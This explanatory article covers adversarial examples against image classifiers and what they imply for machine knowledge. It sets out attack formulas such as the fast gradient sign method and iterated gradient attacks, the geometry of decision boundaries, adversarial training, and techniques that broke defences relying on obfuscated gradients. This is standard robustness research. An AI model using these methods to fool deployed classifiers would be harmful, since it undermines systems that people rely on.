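# Adversarial examples and the limits of what neural networks can know

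## What is an adversarial example, and why does it bear on knowledge?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has built or altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, typically where a person would not. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the image-recognition network GoogLeNet a photograph of a panda, which it labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then added a faint speckled pattern, scaled down to 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled the second "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

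The speckle looks like static, but the researchers calculated it from the network itself, using a method the next section explains. When they gave GoogLeNet the pattern alone, its top label was "nematode", at 8.2% confidence, so the pattern was not a hidden image of a gibbon.

GoogLeNet is a classifier, a system that assigns each input to one of a set of labels. In *Adversarial Examples*, Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) write a classifier as a function f: ℝⁿ → {1, 2, …, k}, which takes an image as a list of n pixel values and returns the number of one of k labels. Nobody knows how to write down a rule that picks out pandas from pixel values, so engineers use a neural network, a long chain of simple functions called layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes the sums through a non-linear step. Engineers set the weights by training. They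 run the network on a large collection of correctly labelled images (the training data), compute how far its outputs are from those labels, and repeatedly shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The finished network's test accuracy is the share of images it labels correctly in the test set, a separate collection of labelled images kept out of training.

The confidence score comes from the last step of the calculation. For each label c the network produces a raw score z_c, and a function called softmax turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

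p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The classifier outputs the label with the largest p, and that p is called its "confidence". The formula for p doesn't guarantee that a network is right 99.3% of the time when its confidence is 99.3%. GoogLeNet's confidence was far higher when it wrongly answered "gibbon" than when it correctly answered "panda".

With these terms the formal definition is short. Take an input x that the classifier f labels correctly, a deliberate change d (the perturbation) and a bound ε. Then x + d is an adversarial example if

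‖d‖ ≤ ε, f(x + d) ≠ f(x) and h(x + d) = h(x),

where h(x) is the label that a person would give to x. The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of size. Researchers who work on images use several, and as Serban and colleagues explain, they measure quite different things: L0 counts the altered pixels, L2 is the straight-line distance between two images treated as points in space, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. The panda's bound was 0.007 in L∞. The researchers could alter every pixel value in the picture, but none by more than that.

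The condition on h makes human judgement the standard. Without it, the definition would give no grounds for calling the switch to "gibbon" a mistake, because the network might have detected a real difference between the two images. The glossary in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) also requires an adversarial example to resemble a valid input "to a human". Ian Goodfellow, who says he coined the term, argued in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that the standard should instead be correctness, because people also make mistakes and fall for optical illusions. On his view, a human labeller is only the best available stand-in for the truth. He would also drop the requirement that the perturbation be small, and count any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake.

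In practice, experiments still rely on human judgment. Paying people to label every altered image would be slow and expensive, so researchers assume that the original image's label still holds for every altered version within distance ε. According to Goodfellow, the bound is meant to keep this assumption true, so it should be as large as possible without changing what the picture shows, whether or not people can see the change. The assumption carries little risk for pictures of pandas, but it is harder to defend where people cannot check the answer.

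### The discovery of 2013

Adversarial examples were discovered a year before the panda example. Much work on image recognition had assumed smoothness, meaning that a network that labels an image correctly should also label its near neighbours correctly, because a tiny change does not turn one kind of object into another. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested this by taking an image and a wrong label of their choice and searching for the smallest change that would make the network output that label. The exact search is too hard, so they used an approximation. For every network and image they tried, they found a misclassified image that was hard to tell from the original by eye. In one demonstration, they altered a random selection of photographs so that AlexNet, an influential image classifier of the time, labelled all of them "ostrich".

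Random noise has a much weaker effect. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that the digits were hardly readable, and the classifier still got 51% of them right. Calculated perturbations about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

They were more surprised to find transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example built against one network to fool others. They split a standard set of 60,000 digit images into halves and trained different networks on each, so networks from different halves shared no training images. Perturbations built against a network from the first half raised the error of a network from the second half to only 5.9%, against 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the same perturbations from an average size of about 0.06 to 0.1, the error rose to 43%, while noise of that size produced 2.7%. A network with a different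 layout, trained on the same half as the original target, misclassified 98% of the enlarged examples. These results are hard to attribute to an accident of one training run or to quirks that a network had memorised from one set of pictures. Separately trained networks share much of whatever the perturbations exploit.

This left unexplained how a network could do well on images it was not trained on, yet misclassify images indistinguishable from them. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial inputs might be so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet so densely scattered that one lies close to nearly every test image, much as there is a rational number close to every real number. They said they did not understand how often such inputs occur.

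Linear models failed under deliberate attack before neural networks did. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology published by the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace the practical history to 2004, when researchers showed that they could defeat the linear classifiers in spam filters. They also credit Battista Biggio and colleagues with independently discovering in 2013 the optimisation method behind the new attacks. These attacks were new in how little the attacker had to change, whereas a spammer might rewrite so much of an email that no reader would take it for the original.

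### Attacks, ordinary errors and changed conditions

How much a successful attack proves depends on the threat model, which is the set of assumptions about what the attacker knows, wants and is allowed to change. In a white-box setting, the attacker has full knowledge of the network, including its weights. In a black-box setting, the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. The attacker may want any wrong label or a specific one. Goodfellow points out that someone trying to get into a secure building by deceiving a face-recognition system gains nothing from being mistaken for a random person. Keeping the weights secret is weak protection because adversarial examples can transfer between networks. An attacker can train a substitute network, build adversarial examples against it, and try them on the target.

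Neural networks can make errors without an attacker. One of the digit networks trained by Szegedy and colleagues mislabelled 1.64% of its unaltered test images. Test accuracy measures errors of this kind, on the assumption that training and test images are drawn independently from the same source.

Distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use, breaks that assumption without anyone intending it. The lighting changes, or people submit phone snapshots to a model trained on well-framed pictures. Goodfellow photographed an apple in a mesh bag with his phone, and a state-of-the-art vision model returned a single tag, "material". An attacker breaks the assumption on purpose, by choosing inputs unlike the training data and by sending one that works again and again.

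Whether an input is an adversarial example or a case of distribution shift can depend on intent. Goodfellow counts his photograph of an apple as an adversarial example because he looked for a setting that would fool the model. If he had taken the same photograph without trying to fool the model, it would have been a case of distribution shift. Small calculated perturbations do seem to be a separate problem, though. Serban and colleagues note that the common techniques for making networks cope with distribution shifts, such as changes in brightness, do not help against these perturbations.

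Adversarial examples bear on knowledge because they reveal errors that test accuracy, which is an average, can hide. An error rate of 1.64% means that mistakes are rare among the images people happened to collect, but the perturbation experiments show that a small change to practically any correctly classified image can make the same network misclassify it. The network's confidence score does not indicate when this has happened. *Algorithmic Robustness* (2023), a study of how computational systems hold up under changing conditions, describes such systems as "confidently wrong".

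### What it takes to know something

Knowing something takes more than being right about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001, last revised January 2026) starts from the analysis that a person knows that P if P is true, the person believes that P, and the person is justified in believing it. The justification condition is meant to exclude luck. If William flips a coin, believes for no particular reason that it will land tails, and turns out to be right, he had a true belief but did not know. Philosophers disagree about what makes a belief justified. Some look to the believer's evidence, while reliabilists look to whether the process that produced the belief usually produces true ones.

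A justified belief can still be true by luck. Around 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described people searching for water on a hot day who think they see some. It is a mirage, but when they reach the spot they find water under a rock. Their belief was true and they had the evidence of their eyes, but what they saw had nothing to do with the water. Nearly all epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, accept that cases like this refute the three-part analysis, but they have not generally agreed on a replacement.

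Suppose that someone who has never seen a panda or a gibbon gives GoogLeNet the original photograph and, from its answer, correctly comes to believe that it shows a panda. If the network is usually right about photographs like this one, a reliabilist can call her belief justified. But the altered picture, which she could not have told apart from the original, would have left her just as sure that it showed a gibbon. Whether she knew or was lucky depends partly on how easily she could have been given the altered picture, because a belief that counts as knowledge could not easily have been false, a requirement philosophers call the safety condition. It also depends on why the network answered "panda". If it relied on something only loosely connected with pandas, her position begins to resemble that of the people with the mirage.

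That is a question about the person. Whether GoogLeNet itself knew anything is a separate question, and confusing the two leads to mistakes in arguments about adversarial examples. *Are language models rational?* (2024) illustrates the difference with a dictionary. We can learn about the world from a dictionary, although it seems doubtful that the dictionary knows anything. Knowledge that a person gains by relying on a network's output is knowledge through the model, while knowledge ascribed to the network itself is knowledge in the model.

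Knowledge in the model is the more demanding idea, since it seems to require something like belief. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) applies five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. Even one that requires only true belief is fairly demanding, because on that view a belief must belong to a system of related beliefs. A classifier that can output "panda" but nothing about bears or bamboo therefore seems a poor candidate for knowledge.

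There are weaker notions of knowledge. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) borrows a distinction from the philosopher Martin Davies between a system that explicitly represents a rule and uses it, and one whose behaviour merely conforms to the rule, with tacit knowledge as a further possibility. Conformity is easy to achieve, because two networks can conform to the same rule while processing their inputs in very different ways. GoogLeNet may conform to the rule "label pandas as pandas" across ordinary photographs, but it departs from the rule on an adversarial example at a distance of 0.007. That is some reason to doubt that anything like the rule was producing its correct answers.

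Either kind of knowledge can exist without the other. People can learn from a dictionary, which knows nothing. An expert may know the answer, but a listener with no grounds for trusting her does not come to know it by hearing her say it.

Three groups have drawn conclusions from these failures. Machine-learning researchers ask why networks are so easy to fool and whether better training can prevent it. Early on, Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that even classifiers with excellent test results are not learning "the true underlying concepts", and compared them to a Potemkin village, a façade that holds up on natural images and fails elsewhere. Philosophers ask whether a system with this weakness can know or understand anything, and whether its users can. Vandenburgh (2023) argues in *Machine Learning and Knowledge* that an algorithm deserves trust only if its users are in a position to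 know that its outputs are correct. Critical AI scholars, who work in history, media theory and social studies of science, examine the assumptions and power relations built into AI. They ask why a research field came to describe the errors of its own machines as the work of an adversary, and what that description hides.

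## How can a change too small to see reverse a network's answer?

The effect is easiest to follow in a classifier much simpler than GoogLeNet. Suppose that a classifier has only two labels, "panda" and "gibbon", and chooses between them with a linear score:

s = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A linear classifier multiplies each of the n pixel values by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score. It labels the image "gibbon" if the score is positive and "panda" if it is negative.

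An attacker who may change each pixel value by at most e should add e wherever the weight is positive and subtract e wherever it is negative. Every change then pushes the score upwards, and the total shift is

e(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = e·m·n,

where m is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign. The limit on each pixel value stays the same however many there are, but the shift grows with their number. Goodfellow and colleagues built their explanation of adversarial examples on this sum.

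A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so n = 150,528. If the weights have an average magnitude of 0.01 and each value changes by the panda's bound of 0.007, each change moves the score by only 0.00007 on average, but together they move it by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. With two labels, softmax reduces to p = 1/(1 + exp(−s)), so a score of −5 gives "gibbon" a probability of 0.7%. Adding 10.5 to the score raises that to 99.6%.

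Random changes of the same size have almost no effect on the score. Suppose every weight has size 0.01 and a coin flip decides whether each of the 150,528 pixel values goes up or down by 0.007. Most of the effects cancel out. A sum of n random steps is typically about √n times as large as one step, so the score moves by about 0.007 × 0.01 × √150,528, or 0.03. The calculated change moves the score √n times as far, or about 388 times.

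Both perturbations alter every pixel value by exactly 0.007, so they are equally large by any of the usual norms. They differ only in direction. The shift in the score is

w·d = ‖w‖ ‖d‖ cos θ,

where the norms are L2 lengths and θ is the angle between the perturbation and the weights. The calculated perturbation points the same way as the weights, so its cosine is 1. The random one typically has a cosine of about 1/388, which puts it within a fifth of a degree of a right angle. This is hard to picture because in three dimensions two random directions are often far from perpendicular. In 150,528 dimensions they almost always are very nearly perpendicular, and a perturbation perpendicular to the weights leaves the score where it was.

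Real linear classifiers fail this way. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they shifted every pixel value by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction given by the weights. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits.

### From a linear score to a deep network

A deep network has no single list of weights for its pixels, but it has an equivalent for small changes to a given image. The error that training reduces is called the loss. Backpropagation works backwards through the layers to find how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. An attacker can hold the weights fixed and use the same procedure to find how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel value. These n numbers are the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL(x, y) for an image x with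 correct label y. A small enough perturbation d changes the loss by about ∇ₓL(x, y)·d, which is the linear score with the entries of the gradient in place of the weights.

The best perturbation for the linear score therefore carries over directly:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

This is the fast gradient sign method, which produced the panda's speckle in a single step. Wiyatno and colleagues describe such attacks as "undoing training", because training changes the weights to reduce the loss, while the attack changes the image to increase it.

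A single step isn't guaranteed to work, because the approximation is exact only for vanishingly small changes, and a strongly curved function could behave quite differently at a distance of ε. In practice, the method works well. With a bound of 0.25, it made a network for handwritten digits misclassify 89.4% of its test images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong labels. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a crude method as evidence that deep networks are nearly linear over the distances that matter. Engineers build networks from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train. For instance, the popular non-linear step called ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so a network that uses it consists of linear pieces joined together.

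Training on random noise gave little or no protection. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two networks on digits after randomly changing each pixel value by up to 0.25, and the one-step attack still produced error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%. This fits the cosine argument, because random changes hardly ever point in the harmful direction.

Near-linearity also helps explain why networks give wrong answers with such high confidence. A linear score keeps growing as the input moves further in the same direction, however unfamiliar the input becomes. The researchers also attacked a shallow network of radial basis function (RBF) units, which respond strongly only to inputs close to a stored pattern. It misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. However, RBF units generalise poorly to images that differ much from the stored pattern.

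A stronger attack takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one, so that it can follow the bends in the function:

x₀ = x, xᵢ₊₁ = Clip(xᵢ + α·sign(∇ₓL(xᵢ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε. After each step, clipping moves any pixel value that is more than ε from the original back to that limit, and any value outside the valid range for an image back to the edge of that range. The total change to any pixel therefore stays within ε, however many steps the attack takes.

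To obtain a particular wrong label t, the attacker replaces y with t and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which lowers the loss for t. Wiyatno and colleagues point out that ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to train and test classifiers, has separate labels for Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes, so an attack that accepts any wrong label may only make the network confuse two similar dogs. One version of the repeated attack targets the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability, and can make it classify a dog as an aeroplane.

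### The boundary near an ordinary image

A decision boundary is the surface on which two labels have equal raw scores. An adversarial example lies just across it, so the size of the smallest successful perturbation gives the distance from the image to the boundary. The DeepFool attack estimates this distance by treating the boundary as flat, stepping to the nearest point on it, and repeating from there. According to Wiyatno and colleagues, it finds perturbations about a tenth as large as those of the one-step method on ImageNet networks.

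Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that for deep networks too, random noise must be about √n times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the label, provided that the boundary does not curve too sharply. For the ImageNet networks they tested, the factor is about 400. If an attacker can only combine m randomly chosen directions, the factor falls to √(n/m), so an attacker with access to 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times the minimum. On four networks, the average measured sizes were within 10% of this prediction. The researchers also built a perturbation entirely out of faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", and the network labelled the resulting image "pineapple".

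The boundary is flat in most directions but not all. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) measured its curvature near 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They found that it curved strongly in a few directions, which were largely the same from one image to the next. When they calculated these directions from 100 training images, the boundary also curved along them near images not used in the calculation. The network was most easily fooled in these directions. Noise confined to 200 of them fooled it far more than noise in the remaining directions, and adversarial perturbations lay much more along them than random noise did.

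The most detailed measurements come from Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the direction in which the decision boundary was closest, then for the closest direction perpendicular to it, and so on up to 50 directions. In an ordinarily trained network, a perturbation with an L2 length of 0.5 was enough to change the label along each of the first ten directions. Spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, such a perturbation changes each value by about 0.009, or a little over two steps on the 255-step scale of an image file. The perturbations became noticeable only beyond the fiftieth direction.

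The researchers also sampled random directions between the ones they had found. The boundary was usually close there too, and its distance changed smoothly, though in some cases it was considerably farther away. An ordinary image therefore has a continuous stretch of boundary near it that extends in dozens of directions. Random noise misses it because a few dozen directions are a tiny share of 3,072. The training method affected these measurements much more than the network's layout or test accuracy did. Adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed images, moved the boundary farther away and flattened it.

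### Why overfitting and isolated pockets fit the evidence badly

Some researchers initially suspected that adversarial examples come from overfitting. A network overfits when it learns accidental details of its training images that do not carry over to new ones. Deep networks have enough adjustable weights to do this, and a boundary between classes that twists around individual training images might well pass close to many other images.

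But overfitting does not fit the transfer results of 2013, because it should produce different errors in different networks. Networks fooled by the same image also often choose the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues altered images to fool a deep network that classifies digits, then gave those images to a simple linear classifier. When both were wrong, they chose the same label 84.6% of the time. The researchers proposed that networks trained on the same task come to resemble the same linear classifier, though they acknowledged that this did not account for every shared mistake.

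Averaging many networks does little to stop these attacks, which suggests that the trouble doesn't lie in the quirks of individual networks. Goodfellow and colleagues combined twelve networks, each trained from a different random starting point. The group's error rate was 91.1% under an attack designed against all twelve, and still 87.9% under an attack designed against only one.

A model that has clearly not overfitted can be fooled too. Szegedy and colleagues trained a linear digit classifier with an extreme penalty on large weights, a standard way of preventing overfitting. It misclassified 21.2% of its training images and 20% of its test images, so it did no better on images it had seen. Perturbations with an average size of 0.14 still reduced its accuracy to zero. With a very light penalty, 0.062 was enough. The heavier penalty made the classifier harder to fool but much less accurate.

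The other early idea came from Szegedy and colleagues, who compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers, rare but close to everything. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrated this with a rule that tells positive numbers from negative ones but gets every rational number wrong. The rule would almost never fail on a number picked at random, yet every number would have misclassified neighbours as close as you like. Such a rule is possible, but it is hard to see why training would produce anything like it.

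The geometry also contradicts the theory that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a digit steadily along the direction of attack, the wrong label persisted over a wide range of distances. Paiton and colleagues found large continuous regions where the pocket theory would predict scattered points. In the 2017 study of classification regions, researchers tested 1,000 pairs of images, each consisting of an ordinary photograph and an image altered to receive the same label. For every pair, they found a continuous path between the two images along which the label never changed. An image wrongly labelled "puma" thus appears to belong to the same connected region as photographs of real pumas. The researchers checked points along each path and did not prove that every region is connected, but if the altered images lay in isolated pockets,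 the search should have failed for at least some pairs.

### Where the linear account falls short

The worked example leaves out that adding pixels normally increases the original score as well as the shift. A shift of 10.5 reverses the answer only if the original score was small enough. Tanay and Griffin tested the effect of adding pixels by enlarging images of digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which multiplied the number of inputs by about 51. Fooling a linear classifier took a change of about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes, whereas a much smaller change should have been enough for the larger images if the number of inputs were decisive.

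They also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Every image was 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half was black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier gave the left half weights near zero and the right half equal weights. To reach its boundary from a black image, an attacker has to turn the whole right half grey, and a person would then also be unsure of the class. High dimension and a linear score are therefore not enough, even together, to produce adversarial examples.

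Their third objection was that the linear classifier for 3s and 7s fails differently from GoogLeNet. Fooling the linear classifier takes a visible change, which looks roughly like an average 3 subtracted from an average 7, or the reverse. The speckle that fooled GoogLeNet on the panda image was invisible and had no recognizable pattern.

Tanay and Griffin proposed that the boundary between classes is tilted. Real images fill only a thin part of the space of possible pixel values and hardly vary in many directions. Suppose each image is described by two numbers, a and b, where a is near −1 for one class and near +1 for the other, and b is practically always 0. The rules "a > 0" and "a + 10b > 0" both classify every image correctly. An attacker has to change a by about 1 to fool the first rule, but can fool the second by changing b by slightly more than 0.1. Measuring accuracy on ordinary images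 can't distinguish the two rules, because b hardly varies in those images.

The same holds when the images vary slightly in the second direction. In one of Tanay and Griffin's calculations, the variance in that direction was a millionth of the variance in the first. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changed the classification of only 0.2% of the images, but it cut the distance from a typical image to the boundary by a factor of about six.

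This account again makes overfitting a possible cause. Tanay and Griffin found that when they relaxed the penalty on large weights, their linear classifier began to fit accidents in the training data by tilting its boundary along directions of low variance. Its test error rose and its adversarial examples became harder to see. They suggested that something similar happens in deep networks. But when they rescaled the pixel values before training, a common preparatory step, the boundary tilted more than in any of the earlier runs, while the test error fell slightly, to 1.2%. This weakens the connection to overfitting as people usually understand it, because a classifier with a badly tilted boundary can still perform well on new images.

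Later work has treated tilting as a partial explanation. *The Dimpled Manifold Model* agrees that boundaries must pass very close to the images but notes that Tanay and Griffin analysed only the linear case. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea to deep networks, conjecturing that adversarial training works by removing the tilt. Serban and colleagues concluded that linearity is not a sufficient explanation, but that Tanay and Griffin had not refuted the linearity explanation. The two ideas are compatible, since a tilt can explain why the boundary is so close, and the sum of many small changes can explain how an attacker crosses it without altering any pixel much.

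The tilt may help networks tell real images apart, in which case straightening the boundary could reduce accuracy. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) moved images along the curved directions and found that the scores responded in much the same way for most images, while movement along the flat directions had hardly any effect. It concluded that the directions in which a network is easy to fool are the ones it generally relies on to classify natural images. This fits Tanay and Griffin's earlier digit experiments, in which a moderate tilt improved accuracy and only a more extreme one reduced it. If the same is true of deep networks, part of their vulnerability comes from patterns that help them get the right answer.

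## Can the vulnerability be trained away?

The obvious remedy is adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed it along with their one-step attack. However, attacks that take many small steps soon fooled networks trained against one-step attacks.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the idea into a precise goal. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. They looked for weights that keep it small even after an attacker has changed every image in the worst way the bound allows:

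min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖d‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + d, y) ]

E stands for the average over images x and their labels y. The inner maximisation is an attack on the network as it currently is, and the outer minimisation is training. In practice, for each batch of images, the computer runs the repeated gradient attack on each image from a random starting point within the bound, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images. If the inner maximum were close to zero for an image, no perturbation within the bound could fool the network on it.

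Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network. The loss has many separate peaks around each image, and a gradient attack climbs only one of them. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by starting the attack from 100,000 random points around the same image. The attacks ended on different peaks of nearly the same height. They concluded that other gradient attacks would probably do no better, although they could not rule out a few isolated higher peaks.

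Mądry and colleagues' best network for handwritten digits was still more than 89% accurate under the strongest attacks they tried, and their CIFAR-10 network was 46% accurate. Both had to be much larger than a network that only has to classify unaltered images. They thought secure neural networks were "within reach" and published their networks as a challenge to attackers.

### Defences that failed on re-examination

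Most other defences of the time did much worse. A gradient attack needs a usable gradient, so a defence that spoils the gradient can look strong even though the adversarial examples still exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, all reported to withstand attackers with full knowledge of the network. Seven relied on spoiled gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, within the threat models that the defences' inventors had chosen.

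Attackers need a different technique for each way of spoiling the gradient. Some defences first pass the image through an operation that has no useful derivative, such as certain kinds of noise removal. Since the operation changes the image only slightly, the attacker can run it normally when computing the output and ignore it when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough over many steps. Other defences add randomness, so the gradient differs from one run to the next, and the attacker averages it over many runs. A few send the image through a long loop of calculations in which the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes extremely large. The attacker can often avoid the loop by restating the problem in other variables.

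Under attack, the six broken defences, all for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet networks, kept between 0% and 9% accuracy. The partly broken one, for digits, kept 55%. The two defences that did not spoil the gradient were both forms of adversarial training. The version by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy, and the other kept 15% against perturbations half as large.

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs of a faulty test: a one-step attack beats a repeated one, an attacker who cannot see the weights beats one who can, or an attack with no size limit sometimes fails, even though it could replace the whole picture. They also pointed out that a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, since a single successful attack refutes the defence. Robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly under the strongest attack tried, is therefore only an upper limit on how robust a network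 is.

### Robust accuracy since 2017

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defences with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and lowers a score when someone finds a stronger attack. In its main CIFAR-10 table the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. For each year that brought a new record, the following table gives the best entry by the leaderboard's current scores, starting with the network by Mądry and colleagues:

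| Year | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

An ordinarily trained network in the same table has 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under attack. Adversarial training clearly works, but after seven years of improvements, more than a quarter of the images were still open to attack. CIFAR-10 is also an easy case. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of equally small pictures, the best known accuracy under attack is 42.66%.

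Some scores above the record were later revised down. MeanSparse, which modifies the 2024 network after training, reached 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to it reduced this to 73.10%. Another entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. A proof of robustness avoids this problem because it covers every attack within the bound, including those nobody has thought of. But the leaderboard's only entry marked as verifiably robust is much less accurate, with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy of 44.73% on unaltered images.

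The record has stood since 2024. *VanillaBench* (July 2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary networks, used 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard, none newer than 2024. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) reported 76.63% at the same bound for a randomised network that had no adversarial training. This figure is not directly comparable with the table because the test was a version of AutoAttack for randomised defences, which averages the gradient over 20 runs. The best earlier result for a randomised defence under this test was 71.29%. Athalye and colleagues broke earlier randomised defences.

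Recent records owe much to extra data and computing power. The 2023 network trained on 50 million synthetic images and the 2024 one on 300 million. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who built the 2024 network, also estimated how far this approach can go. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted the loss under attack with a formula that, for perfect synthetic images, reduces to

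L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow. The constant E remains, and it corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Getting close to that level would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

To find out why the curve should level off below 100%, three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network had got wrong. The team judged 727 of these images invalid, because the attack had left no clear trace of the original object or had turned it into something else. If people would get every image right that the network got right, the average person would score 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. That assumption is generous, the group of people was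 tiny, and the attacks were designed to fool the network rather than people. Even so, the result casts doubt on the usual assumption that the original label holds for every image within distance ε, because some of the images the leaderboard counts as failures no longer show what their labels say. When Bartoldson and colleagues recalculated the scores without the invalid images, the network rose to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%, which still leaves a gap of about 17 points.

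### Theorems that call the vulnerability unavoidable

Other work tries to show that no training method could remove the vulnerability, because of how distances behave in high dimensions. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied the artificial task of telling points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3 around the same centre. They proved that if a classifier gets even a small share of the inner sphere wrong, most points on that sphere must be close to an error, wherever the errors are.

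To see why, suppose a classifier gets 1% of the surface of a unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions wrong. Among all regions of that area, the one that stays farthest from everything else is a cap, the piece that a flat cut slices off. We can make the cut at right angles to the first coordinate axis. For a random point on the sphere, the first coordinate follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√1000, or 0.032, because the squares of all 1,000 coordinates add up to 1. The top 1% of a bell curve begins 2.33 standard deviations above its center, so the cap begins where the first coordinate is about 2.33 × 0.032, or 0.074. By symmetry, 99% of all points have a first coordinate above −0.074, which puts them within about 2 × 0.074 ≈ 0.15 of the cap. Any other region with 1% of the area also has at least 99% of the points within that distance. By comparison, two random points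 on this sphere are typically about 1.41 apart.

Greater accuracy reduces the vulnerability only slowly. Cutting the classifier's error rate from 1% to 0.01% moves the edge of the cap from 0.074 to 0.118.

Gilmer and colleagues saw the same thing in practice. They trained a network on 50 million points from the two spheres in 500 dimensions, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. A deliberate search still found errors on the inner sphere, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

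The theorem assumes that the points are spread evenly over the sphere and that the classifier makes some errors. A perfect classifier is still possible, and a simpler network with unlimited training data learned to separate the two spheres without error. The theorem also does not carry over easily to images. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error region that contained 1% of the images but lay at an average distance of 6.59 from them. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, much closer than the geometry requires.

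Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a more general result. Let each pixel value run from 0 to 1, so that all possible images fill a cube with one dimension per value, and choose a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. A random image from that class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε, with a probability of at least

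1 − U·exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

U measures how concentrated the class is by the highest density it reaches anywhere in the cube. It equals 1 if the class's images are spread evenly over the whole cube. With U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is at least 99.97%, even though ε is small compared with the distance of about 55 between opposite corners of the cube for CIFAR-10 images.

The guarantee of vulnerability applies only to a classifier that must label every point of the cube, including the meaningless static that makes up nearly all of it. A classifier that may answer "don't know" can avoid this, though an attacker could then push images into "don't know". The guarantee also depends on the choice of norm. For the leaderboard's bound of 8/255 on each pixel value, the formula gives a negative number, so it provides no guarantee for that case.

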